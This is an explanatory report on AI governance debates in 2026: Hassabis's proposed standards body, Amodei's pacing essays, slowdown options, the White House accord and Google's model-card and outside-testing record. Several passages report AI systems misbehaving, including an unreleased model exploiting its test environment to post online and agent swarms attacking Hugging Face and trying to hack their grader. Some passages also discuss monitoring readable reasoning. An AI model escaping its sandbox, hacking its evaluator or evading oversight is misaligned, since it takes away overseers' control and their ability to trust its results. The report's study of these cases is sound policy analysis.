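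Hassabis wrote that the body could also coordinate a slowdown in development among all the Frontier Labs if the situation became serious enough. He did not say what would trigger a slowdown or who would check that the labs complied.

### Amodei's aviation regulator

A month earlier, Amodei had proposed a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA must certify an airliner's design before the plane can carry paying passengers in the United States, and it can ground the plane afterwards. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), the main difference between the two proposals is the power to block a release, which Amodei's agency would have from its first day.

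| | Hassabis's standards body | Amodei's federal agency |
|---|---|---|
| Power to block a release | None at first; later, a model would need a pass for the US market | The agency, from the first day |
| Who pays | Mostly the AI industry | Presumably Congress, perhaps with fees from industry |
| Law needed | None for voluntary tests; almost certainly a new law for compulsory ones | A law creating the agency and its powers |
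| How soon it could start | Within months, by Hassabis's estimate | After Congress acts |

Hassabis's plan would also eventually need Congress to act. FINRA can discipline brokers because the law gives the SEC authority over them, but an AI laboratory is not a broker, even if it sells shares to the public. To require a pass from every frontier developer, the government would therefore need a new law or would have to interpret an existing one broadly, as Lutnick did with export controls.

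Starting with a voluntary body would allow testing to begin while Congress debated, and legislators could then make a working system compulsory. But they might never do so, because companies could cite a respectable testing body as a reason not to pass a law.

Amodei's agency would not automatically be independent of the companies either. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. AI also has a shortage of outside experts, probably a worse one, so a federal agency might depend on the companies to explain their models to it.

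### Who supported it

Altman called the proposal "thoughtful". Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called it "an important piece" and said he wanted to avoid "any one model drop that breaks the world". Musk thought it was a good starting point for discussions. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also praised it, although the company's chief executive wanted a stronger agency.

More surprisingly, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI czar, also saw merit in the proposal. Sacks has generally opposed anything like a licence for AI models, but Kahn reported that he preferred the proposed body to direct government regulation of frontier AI.

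After the events of June, the companies had an obvious reason to like a predictable process. Anthropic and OpenAI had both complained that the government's interventions were excessive, and they could plan around a published test with a 30-day limit much more easily than an overnight order. Their support may still be sincere, but the plan they praised would at first let them ignore the results, so their praise is weak evidence that they would accept the compulsory version.

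The White House was already considering something similar. On 17 July Bloomberg reported that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Trump had not yet reviewed the plan, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), which republished the report. Hassabis planned to lobby in Washington the following week for his own version.

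### What happens to a dangerous model?

Nate Soares was disappointed that Hassabis wanted a body to find out whether models were dangerous "with no plan for what to do once they are". *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, by thezvi, includes this and other objections.

Soares slightly overstates his case, since under the compulsory rules developers could not sell a dangerous model in the US, and the body might coordinate a slowdown. But the weights of an unsold model would still be on the developer's computers, where somebody might steal them or the model might cause harm itself.

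Eli Tyre, another critic, asked about a model that a company never plans to release and uses only to build more powerful AI. Hassabis counted the 30 days back from release, so such a model would apparently not be reviewed. Aaron Scher considered this a serious gap because he thinks much of the risk comes from models that companies use internally.

A case in the news that same month supports them. OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in its restricted test environment so it could post a result on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Kahn reported that OpenAI paused the model and developed new safeguards. A review shortly before release would have come too late to prevent this, because it happened while OpenAI was still testing the model privately.

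Either of two proposed changes would close this gap by extending the scheme to systems that customers never see. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, recommended that companies commit for several years to giving evaluators access to internal models and the money to test them. In late November Amodei suggested a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. Either change would cost the companies considerably more than Hassabis's original version.

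Some critics would not be satisfied even then. Connor Leahy wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. Scher wants a long-term treaty to halt its creation, and doubts that the proposed body could verify or enforce a slowdown. They are right that Hassabis's remedy sounds much milder than the danger he describes. He could reply that a testing body, unlike a treaty, is achievable now, and that a government considering a halt would need good tests to know when to impose one.

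### When would the tests become compulsory?

Hassabis wrote that formal rules could follow quickly once the tests had proved "effective and robust". He didn't say who would decide that, or by when. Yoshua Bengio understood the practical case for starting voluntarily but called for "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules. He also wanted independent auditors to check whether companies had met the standards.

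A company that wanted to delay compulsory testing could make many reasonable-sounding arguments. Nguyen and colleagues, who include a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, wrote that there was no settled science of testing frontier models. Models can change after a test, and results often come without a statement of their uncertainty. They recommended certifying a company's procedures and monitoring its models continuously, rather than relying on a single day's results.

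If "effective and robust" means that the tests reliably predict real danger, the voluntary phase could last well past the date when Hassabis himself expects AGI. A fixed end date would prevent this, but companies would have to pass some tests that nobody fully trusts yet. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, would probably accept that tradeoff. He pointed out that international standards bodies in banking succeeded because countries and firms that ignored them faced real penalties.

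### Could the companies capture it?

Capture happens when a regulator starts to serve the industry it supervises, for example by being lenient towards its members. FINRA's critics think it has been too lenient. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerages that fund it over small investors. Brad Bennett, its former enforcement chief, said its fines were so low that some large brokerages found them cheaper than obeying the rules.

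Kahn also gave a more concrete example from FINRA's record, its new power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" as a warning to investors. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities disputes, found that FINRA labelled none in the first year, although public records suggested that at least 13 qualified. SLCG is not neutral, because its clients include people who sue brokers, but the label gave investors no warning that year if FINRA never used it.

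Hassabis's independent majority is meant to prevent this. FINRA has a similar safeguard, since its public governors must outnumber those from industry, but the complaints continue. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also wanted to separate the funding, so that AI companies could pay for shared testing equipment but not for deciding what counts as safe. Mowshowitz said that if AI gets a FINRA, it also needs an SEC to supervise it.

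A captured body might also be too strict with newcomers, who, as Axios noted, lack the lawyers, security teams and government contacts of Google and its main rivals. Sacks made this argument in late November against Amodei's plan for compulsory audits. He called the requirements "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and said they would not work for the many small, specialised models that businesses use.

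The exemption for non-frontier models answers most of this objection. A start-up with a modest model for reading invoices would never have to deal with the standards body. But the exemption wouldn't help a start-up that was about to catch up with Google, which is the competitor Google has most reason to fear. It is also unclear how the rules would apply to a small company that customised a freely available frontier model for its own use. The original model may have passed its tests, but customising it can remove its safeguards. An independent board would have to decide how much retesting was justified, and Google should probably have no vote on that.

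### What hold would it have over Chinese developers?

Hassabis's framework could apply to frontier models from any country, but the only incentive he described was access to the US market. Kahn thought this could be quite effective for ordinary products. Many countries rely on the US Food and Drug Administration's judgement of new medicines and might come to rely on an American AI test in the same way. The market incentive would not affect a government building a model for its own army.

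Three days after the essay came out, the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a model that rivalled more expensive systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. A Chinese developer with few American customers would lose little by skipping the tests. If it published the weights, Americans could still download the model. The US government could forbid American companies to host an untested model, but criminals could run one without those companies' help.

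This is awkward for Hassabis, because he told Axios that within 18 months, open-source models beyond any government's control could have dangerous cyber abilities and pose far graver biological and nuclear threats. He added that the major laboratories' future models would also be dangerous, and the proposed body would have much more influence over those.

Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese company Zhipu, rejects the whole approach and argues that broad access to AI makes people more secure. Some evidence supports him. The AI company Hugging Face said in July that it had used a Chinese model to fight off an autonomous cyberattack because the guardrails on American models hindered its defense. Wide access could well help defenders of computer networks, who can repair a flaw in hours. The argument is weaker for biology, because a new vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute.

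Testing American models first would still reduce the danger as long as American companies led the field, and it might give China something to copy or join.

### What existed by December 2026

Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body operating "before year-end". In September, The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing creating a standards body themselves. OpenAI confirmed this on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

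Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies had first wanted federal oversight but were now going ahead without it. They hoped to launch it at the end of the year or in early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Unlike FINRA, which the SEC oversees, such a body would have no government agency behind it, so it could test models and publish standards but could not keep a model off the market.

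On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* described the four layers of control to which the companies committed themselves:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
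- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently
- an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the auditors' reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Google would satisfy the accord by hiring an auditor it chooses. Hassabis's body would have given every frontier model the same tests, so people could compare the results. The accord has no common tests, no review period before release and no penalties, and no federal agency supervises it. It goes further than his essay in one respect, by applying controls during training, when a model may be dangerous long before its release.

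Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it may also have some legal force. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* noted that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might punish a company that broke its public promises. The commission had already opened an investigation into several AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). But the commission would have to show that a company had misled people, not that its model was unsafe.

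In early October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton might let the industry create a self-regulatory organisation, so Hassabis's idea was still possible. Daws also reported that Vinh Nguyen, one of the three authors who had examined the FINRA plan, suggested dialogue with China as one of the task force's priorities. The American and Chinese governments had agreed in September to hold talks on AI. Talks could eventually lead to shared tests, but they don't give an American body the right to examine a Chinese model.

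The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and had 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Ashley Gold, 2026) reported that the task force had commissioned a study of the risks to cybersecurity and biosecurity and of how to keep models under control. The president's science and technology council, which Sacks co-chairs, would write the study.

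On 30 November Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. He said he looked forward to working with governments "to get this balance right". The same day Amodei asked for a legal power to block training as well as releases, arguing that only a law could make every company comply. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios column republished by Ya Libnan, said there had been no new laws and no real enforcement in the 11 weeks since Amodei's first appeal.

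The accord's signatories met administration officials on 3 December and agreed on deadlines. Each company would form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December, and would have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The board committees would aim to meet by the same January date. Hassabis had hoped that a single independent body would be testing everyone's models by the end of December, when Google was instead due to have hired its own auditor.

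## What have they said about racing and slowing down?

The standards body that Hassabis proposed in July 2026 could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the situation became serious enough. He was already uneasy about the race between them in January 2023, when he used his TIME interview to ask competitors to take more care. But "slowing down" can mean several things, and some of them would require Google to give up far more than others would.

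### Three ways to slow down

Imagine three companies that are level with one another and that each finish a stronger model every four months.

In a unilateral pause, one company stops for a year regardless of what the others do. The other two each finish three more models in that time, so the first company falls three generations behind.

In a conditional pause, the company stops or slows down only if its two rivals do the same. That way it doesn't fall behind them, but if any one company refuses, all three continue at full speed.

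With a slower pace, companies keep building models but take longer over each one. If they take six months instead of four, they finish two models a year rather than three and have two extra months per model for testing and repairs. A company can slow down on its own or make its slowdown depend on its rivals, and the second option is a kind of conditional pause.

A conditional pause also needs a trigger. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for frontier developers, bases the trigger on tests for dangerous capabilities and describes four versions. In the loosest, pausing is voluntary and developers face only public pressure. In the second, developers agree in advance on the conditions under which they would all pause. In the third, a single auditor tests every developer's models, and all developers pause if any model fails. In the strictest, the law requires developers to run the tests and to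 pause if they discover dangerous capabilities. Developers resume only once they meet certain safety thresholds. A company that says only that it would pause if others did leaves most of these details undecided, including who would check.

### The early warnings

At the Paris summit in February 2025, Hassabis told Axios that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep the technology safe. He wanted international rules because "otherwise you'll get nations competing". He asked governments, companies, academics and civil society to come together, "hopefully, in time", but he had no specific plan for getting them to do so and did not suggest that anyone slow down in the meantime.

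He came closer to that in January 2026, shortly before Davos. In *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, Albergotti (2026) reported that Hassabis thought the industry was running into limits on how fast it could go. Hassabis said "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast," because people had a lot to think through before AGI arrived, from commercial to philosophical questions.

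He was describing two things that were slowing AI unintentionally. One was a shortage of components, especially the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The other was secrecy. Commercial pressure had made companies publish less of their research, which he called a shame but understandable, and ideas now spread more slowly. By this account, competition both speeds up and slows down AI. People at the top laboratories had usually told Albergotti that secrecy made no difference because staff changed employers so often.

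So Hassabis was welcoming a slower pace that Google had not chosen. At the time, the company was planning an unprecedented expansion of its data centres, and the worldwide rush to build data centres was increasing competition for scarce chips and memory.

### The pause question at Davos

In an interview on 20 January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate for a pause in developing bigger models if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause too, to give regulation time to catch up and society time to adjust (Stellar Moments, *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age*, 2026).

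"I think so," he replied.

New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduced the rest of his answer from a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright. Hassabis said he had always dreamed that researchers would collaborate scientifically as AGI came near. He returned to his idea of a CERN for AI, where philosophers, social scientists and economists might join technologists in working out what people want from AGI and how it could benefit everyone.

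But he said a pause by one company, one nation, or "even the West" would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on some minimum standards. He added that international cooperation would have to change before AGI could get the rigorous scientific treatment he wanted.

Hassabis's "I think so" supports a pause only under a demanding condition. He widened Chang's condition from agreement among the other big companies to agreement by the world, which adds governments and any smaller developer that might carry on alone. The end of his sentence loosens the condition, though, since countries could agree on minimum standards and still let companies build bigger models. The CERN he described would not be a pause either, because its researchers would still be taking the final steps to AGI, only together and more carefully. His yes was clear, but he did not expect the condition to be met,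 and he spent most of the remaining time on something else.

AI safety campaigners praised the answer online, but Wright called it "a pretty easy thing to say" because nobody expected all the other companies to agree any time soon.

Hassabis gave up nothing by giving Chang this answer, but it went further than Amodei was willing to go later that year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons was that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, which would not be a concern in Chang's scenario, where everybody pauses. His other reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, would still apply. Hassabis also talks constantly about the benefits, but he didn't use them to argue against a pause when Chang asked.

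### "Only one actor"

In April 2026 Hassabis appeared at an event in London with Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote his biography, *The Infinity Machine*. Ahmed (2026), in *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower*, wrote that Hassabis enjoys a commercial fight and had said "This is war" when ChatGPT launched. But Hassabis told the audience he had a "gnawing feeling" about something much bigger than the commercial race, which was "getting AGI safely over the line for humanity".

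He said he was going to try, but that Google DeepMind was "only one actor in this now", alongside five or six other leaders and the Chinese laboratories. He wanted more international coordination on safety, but again said that geopolitics made it very hard.

At the end somebody asked Mallaby whether the world could trust Hassabis with such a task. Mallaby had talked to Hassabis for more than 30 hours and to about 100 people around him, and was very confident that Hassabis's values were good. He may well be right, but if Hassabis is only one actor among many, his values only partly determine what happens. The audience would have learned more from hearing what Hassabis would do if the coordination never came.

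By July he was calling the race "extremely intense". In a passage of his essay that thezvi quoted, he was confident that people could deal with AI's technical risks, but "only if we give ourselves the time and space" to get the next step right.

### Amodei asks everybody to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of Google's main rivals, wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, going after targets unrelated to their task and trying to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over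 the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

He proposed three steps, which companies and governments would not have to take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders continuing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models.
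2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreement with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Evaluators do not slow a company down by themselves, but they could tell its rivals whether it had slowed down. Without that knowledge, few companies would keep to an agreement for long.

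Amodei wrote that some forms of the second step are "legally challenging" and would need government support. He probably had competition law in mind, since regulators could treat an agreement between rivals to hold back their products as a cartel. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wanted companies to start setting standards voluntarily while legislators worked on laws, and he said no slowdown should let China overtake the United States and its allies. He therefore wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips and better protect American models from theft.

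The call was for a slower pace, which Amodei wrote did not mean halting training or technical progress. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense at the time because models were too weak to deceive anyone to a significant degree. Using a pause to study their alignment, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought researchers could learn a great deal from the models of 2026, and that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent the time on alignment.

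### How Google DeepMind answered

Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would adopt embedded evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk also endorsed the call to slow down. He added that research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public.

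Hassabis replied that the essay pointed to the right way forward and that some details still needed settling. Infobae published his words in Spanish. It was his plainest support yet for a slower pace that did not depend on the whole world agreeing first. But he had stopped running Gemini more than five weeks earlier, so other people at Google would have had to slow the work. The details also matter a great deal. His reply, as reported, was compatible with Google taking a few extra weeks over each model, which it could easily accept, and with an outside body telling Google when it could train the next one, which would be much harder for it to accept.

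The governments were much less receptive. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, wrote that Trump had refused a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The worldwide agreement Hassabis had asked for at Davos still looked remote, since even a milder proposal had met this resistance.

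Bilal Chughtai, a former Google DeepMind safety researcher who was not one of its leaders, made a blunter statement on 14 September. He called for developers to coordinate and warned that AI could "kill all humans". CNA's *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'* (2026) reported his view that the time to avoid this could be running out. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, had issued a similar warning the week before.

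Researchers who resign and speak out are not a representative sample of their colleagues, since the most worried people have the most reason to leave. But their warnings are also hard to dismiss as advertising for their employer's products. Chughtai wanted much the same thing as Hassabis, who had been asking for coordination for years, but Chughtai was far more direct about what might happen without it.

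### Legg and the DeepMind Institute

Legg gave his opinion two days later, at the launch of the DeepMind Institute. Google and Google DeepMind set up the institute as a forum for their own and outside researchers to address the biggest questions about AGI, according to Curi's (2026) *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*. Legg directs it with Hassabis and Manyika, and is also its managing editor. According to the announcement, contributors would not always agree and would probably change their minds, Cadena 3 reported in *Google DeepMind inaugura un instituto para ampliar el debate*.

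Legg warned the same day that AI must not outpace safety controls. He called Amodei's proposal "interesting directionally" and "worth considering", according to CNA's summary of a Financial Times interview. His response was cooler than Hassabis's, but both men liked the proposal's direction and neither said how far Google should follow it.

Legg may not have been judging the whole proposal. CNA described it as a call to slow the *release* of frontier models, while Amodei had asked companies to improve them more slowly. A company could delay its releases and still train at full speed, using each unreleased model to help build the next, which was the first of Amodei's two worries. Musk's remark about keeping new capabilities from the public fits this weaker version of the proposal. If Legg also had that version in mind, he was lukewarm about a fairly mild request.

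The DeepMind Institute included Hassabis's July essay, with its clause on slowing down, among its first publications. It also published an essay in which Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan suggest a more technical kind of restraint. Hassabis wanted his standards body to check whether models reason in text people can read, but new designs could lead the most powerful models to do more of their reasoning in calculations nobody can read.

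Shah and Dragan suggested, as one option, limiting "opaque serial depth", the amount of step-by-step computation that a model can do without leaving a readable trace. Another option is to require developers to show that people can monitor a less readable system as well as a more readable one.

Such a limit would rule out certain designs but would not stop anybody from training bigger models. If those designs were the most capable, a company that respected the limit when its rivals did not would fall behind. Shah and Dragan wanted developers and regulators to face this kind of trade-off openly. Neither Hassabis nor Legg was as specific in September about what Google might have to give up.

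### October to December 2026

When Hassabis spoke in Dublin in October about the year's AI hacks, he does not seem to have repeated his support for a slower pace. He said that an international standards body would have to be nimble to avoid stifling innovation, with a certification process "proportionate with the risks" that could change quickly, according to The Indian Express. He also called for secure environments in which to test agents before release, and suggested letting defenders use new systems to repair software "maybe before they're generally released", as Cybernews' *Google’s AI prodigy drops major warning in Dublin* reported. Giving defenders early access would delay general release, perhaps by weeks or months, but the developer could keep working on the next model in the meantime.

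Kavukcuoglu's first notable remarks on pace since he took over appeared in a Financial Times interview on 30 November. "Being at the frontier is priority zero," he said, using engineers' slang for something that comes before even the most urgent priority. Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, reported that he credited recursive self-improvement with the recent leap in Gemini's capabilities. He said Google would keep human oversight of the process because of concerns about losing control. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* described the same process as AI systems helping to develop future models. That sounds closer to the "soft" self-improvement Hassabis had described in May than to machines building their successors with little human help.

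Amodei published his second essay the same day. He proposed legislation that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and announced steps that Anthropic would take on its own. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wanted the law to require. Still, he was slowing his company a little because of the same process that Kavukcuoglu was crediting with Google's recovery. Google's leaders do not appear to have answered the second essay or announced a delay of their own.

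Their main statements can be sorted by what each would have Google do.

| Date | Who | Position | Kind of slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Hassabis | A race makes AI harder to keep safe | None, though he wanted international rules |
| January 2026, before Davos | Hassabis | Slower progress "may be a good thing" | Slower pace, caused by shortages and secrecy |
| January 2026, at Davos | Hassabis | Would advocate a pause if all the others agreed | Conditional pause |
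| April 2026 | Hassabis | Safe AGI matters more than the commercial race | None, though he wanted coordination |
| July 2026 | Hassabis | Frontier laboratories might slow down together | Conditional pause |
| September 2026 | Hassabis | Amodei's essay points the right way | Slower pace |
| September 2026 | Legg | Amodei's proposal is "worth considering" | Slower pace, possibly only of releases |
| October 2026 | Hassabis | Defenders could get new systems first | Slower releases |
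| November 2026 | Kavukcuoglu | Being at the frontier is "priority zero" | None |

Nobody on the list offered to pause unilaterally. Hassabis gave his clearest support for stopping while he still ran Gemini, but only for a situation he thought unlikely. By the time he endorsed something companies could begin at once, another man ran Gemini and was talking about staying ahead.

### Did Google agree to embedded evaluators?

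Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Google does not appear to have made the same promise. Outlook India and Alberto both reported that OpenAI would follow Anthropic, and Alberto named Hassabis only as a supporter of the essay. These reports are fairly weak evidence, since Google could have made private arrangements, but a public commitment would have been news.

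In October, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. The team would publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic said evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

OpenAI's version is narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations. thezvi examined the agreements in detail in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research would have six people inside the company for four months to look for signs that models were covertly working against their developers. METR would examine one large training run. Transluce would spend six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire would study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's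 researchers.

thezvi welcomed the work but pointed out that the evaluators had no access to the company's internal chat and could talk only to certain staff. None of the four would check whether OpenAI followed its own safety commitments, which was the main purpose of the idea. Mikita Balesni, who had recently lost his job as a safety researcher there, recalled watching outside auditors haggle with the company over small improvements in access, and asking colleagues why, since Altman had already promised it publicly. Nobody had a good answer.

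Google did accept a looser obligation in the White House accord, which requires it to use an outside auditor or evaluator. But OpenAI regards its own limited arrangement as fulfilling the accord, and thezvi found that plausible. Google could probably meet its obligation in a similar way.

Google DeepMind had also been working on a different form of outside testing. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced a pilot in late August that used cryptographically secure environments to make benchmark results for proprietary models more trustworthy. "Double-blind" presumably means that the developer can't see the test questions and the tester can't see the model's weights. This could be very useful for the unpublished tests Hassabis wants his standards body to run, because neither side would have to trust the other with its secrets. But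 benchmarks measure what a model can do, so outsiders couldn't use the results to check whether Google's staff were following their safety rules or how quickly Google was training its next model. Rivals would need to know that training speed before they could rely on Google to keep to a joint slowdown.

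## How has Google released its models, and did it keep its safety promises?

Google has made three voluntary safety promises since 2023. It made two to governments, and the third is its own Frontier Safety Framework. All three leave so much to Google's judgement that outsiders can rarely prove it has broken one. Google has not publicly promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

### The promises to governments

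On 21 July 2023 Google and six other American companies accepted voluntary commitments at the White House. They agreed to test models before release, using outside experts as well as their own staff, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or hacking. They would share information about risks with governments and with one another, and protect unreleased model weights from theft. They also promised to publish a report, including their safety evaluations, on every significant new public release of a model more powerful overall than any already on the market. The text set no deadline for the reports, and the companies would decide which releases were significant.

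Sixteen companies, including Google, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Each promised to publish a framework with thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. If it couldn't reduce them enough, it would not develop or deploy the model. The companies would be open about how they applied these rules, except where openness would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They would explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in assessing risks. Each company could choose its own thresholds, and the agreement included no penalties.

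### The release record

Most of the model card dates below come from Google DeepMind's own list, *Model cards*. It gives the date each card was last updated, so the first version may be older. For several Flash models, the cheaper and faster line, the card's date is also the best evidence of when the model launched.

| Release | Date | Model card or safety report | Gap in days | Outside testing before release |
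|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | 21 March 2023 | None on Google's list | – | Invited users, but no named safety evaluator |
| Gemini 1.0 | 6 December 2023 | Technical report, same day | 0 | Outside experts, unnamed |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 February 2025 (general release) | 15 April 2025 | Up to 69 | Not established |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 | Google later cited outside tests, without dates |
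| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Same day | 0 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and others |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | Same day | 0 | Not established |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | Same day | 0 | None named in the card |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 July 2026 | Same day | 0 | None named in the card |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | Same day | 0 | None named in the card |
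| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | Same day | 0 | None named in the card |
| Gemini 4 Argon, first users | 30 September 2026 | 13 October 2026 | 13 | US government process; independent testers |
| Gemini 4 Argon, wider access | 13 October 2026 | Same day | 0 | As above |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, first users | 28 October 2026 | Not on Google's list on 5 November | At least 8 | US government process |
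| Gemini 4 Neon | About 18 November 2026 | Same day | 0 | None mentioned in the launch post |

Google published its model cards much more promptly after the spring of 2025. From Gemini 3 Pro onwards, for every model in the table with a known card date, the card was available on the day ordinary customers got the model. The two exceptions, Argon and Carbon, went first to a small group of security specialists.

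The last column improved much less. When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro, it named the British institute and several firms that had tested the model. Kavukcuoglu said the company invested in a lot of testing "both internally and externally" (Albergotti, 2025, *Google releases highly anticipated Gemini 3*), but added that nothing could replace hundreds of millions of users trying a model in many different ways. That is true of most faults in a chatbot, but relying on users to discover that a model can help somebody make a pathogen would be dangerous. A reader commenting on a review by thezvi complained that the safety documents themselves didn't name the outside testers, so nobody could ask those testers whether Google had described their findings fairly.

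### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said it "leads common benchmarks by meaningful margins", as Fortune (2025) reported. Google published no model card. Within days, people could use the model for free in the Gemini app. Critics accused Google of breaking the promises it had made to the White House and at the Seoul summit.

Google answered that the release was experimental. It said it had tested the model for safety and would publish the documentation when the model became generally available.

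The first card came out on 16 April and was six pages long. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, called it meagre and worrying. A Google spokesperson told Fortune that a more complete report would follow "once per model family". Bankston feared this meant Google might stop publishing separate results for versions it had fine-tuned for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model.

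The 9 May update to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) confirmed that Google would not publish the detailed report until the model was generally available. Google declared the model generally available on 17 June and published *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on the whole family, twelve weeks after people started using 2.5 Pro.

On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind in an open letter of violating the Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI UK organised the letter, and the signers included Des Browne, a former defence secretary. They asked Google to count a model as deployed as soon as the public could use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name its outside testers. Google still defended itself by saying it had labelled the March release experimental. It also told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments,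 and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5. In that statement, Google didn't say whether they had tested the model before its release.

The experimental label is a weak defense under the White House commitment, which covers public releases and makes no exception for experimental ones. The model was also powerful enough to be covered if Google's benchmark claims were right. Google had put it in a free app, whereas a delay in documentation would have been reasonable for an unfinished model given to a few hundred testers.

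Google could have made a better argument by pointing out that the White House commitment set no deadline, because it did eventually publish both a model card and a full report. The Seoul commitments are even looser. They require companies to assess risks before deployment, which Google said it had done, and to be open about the process, again without a date. Google therefore met the literal terms of the Seoul commitments if its account of the testing is accurate. But it failed to fulfill the clear purpose of the White House commitment, because people used a leading model for 22 days without any published safety results.

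The label also doesn't explain why Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had been in general release since 5 February, apparently had no card until April either. That model was probably outside the White House commitment's scope, because stronger ones were already on sale. But the delay suggests Google had fallen behind on its paperwork generally.

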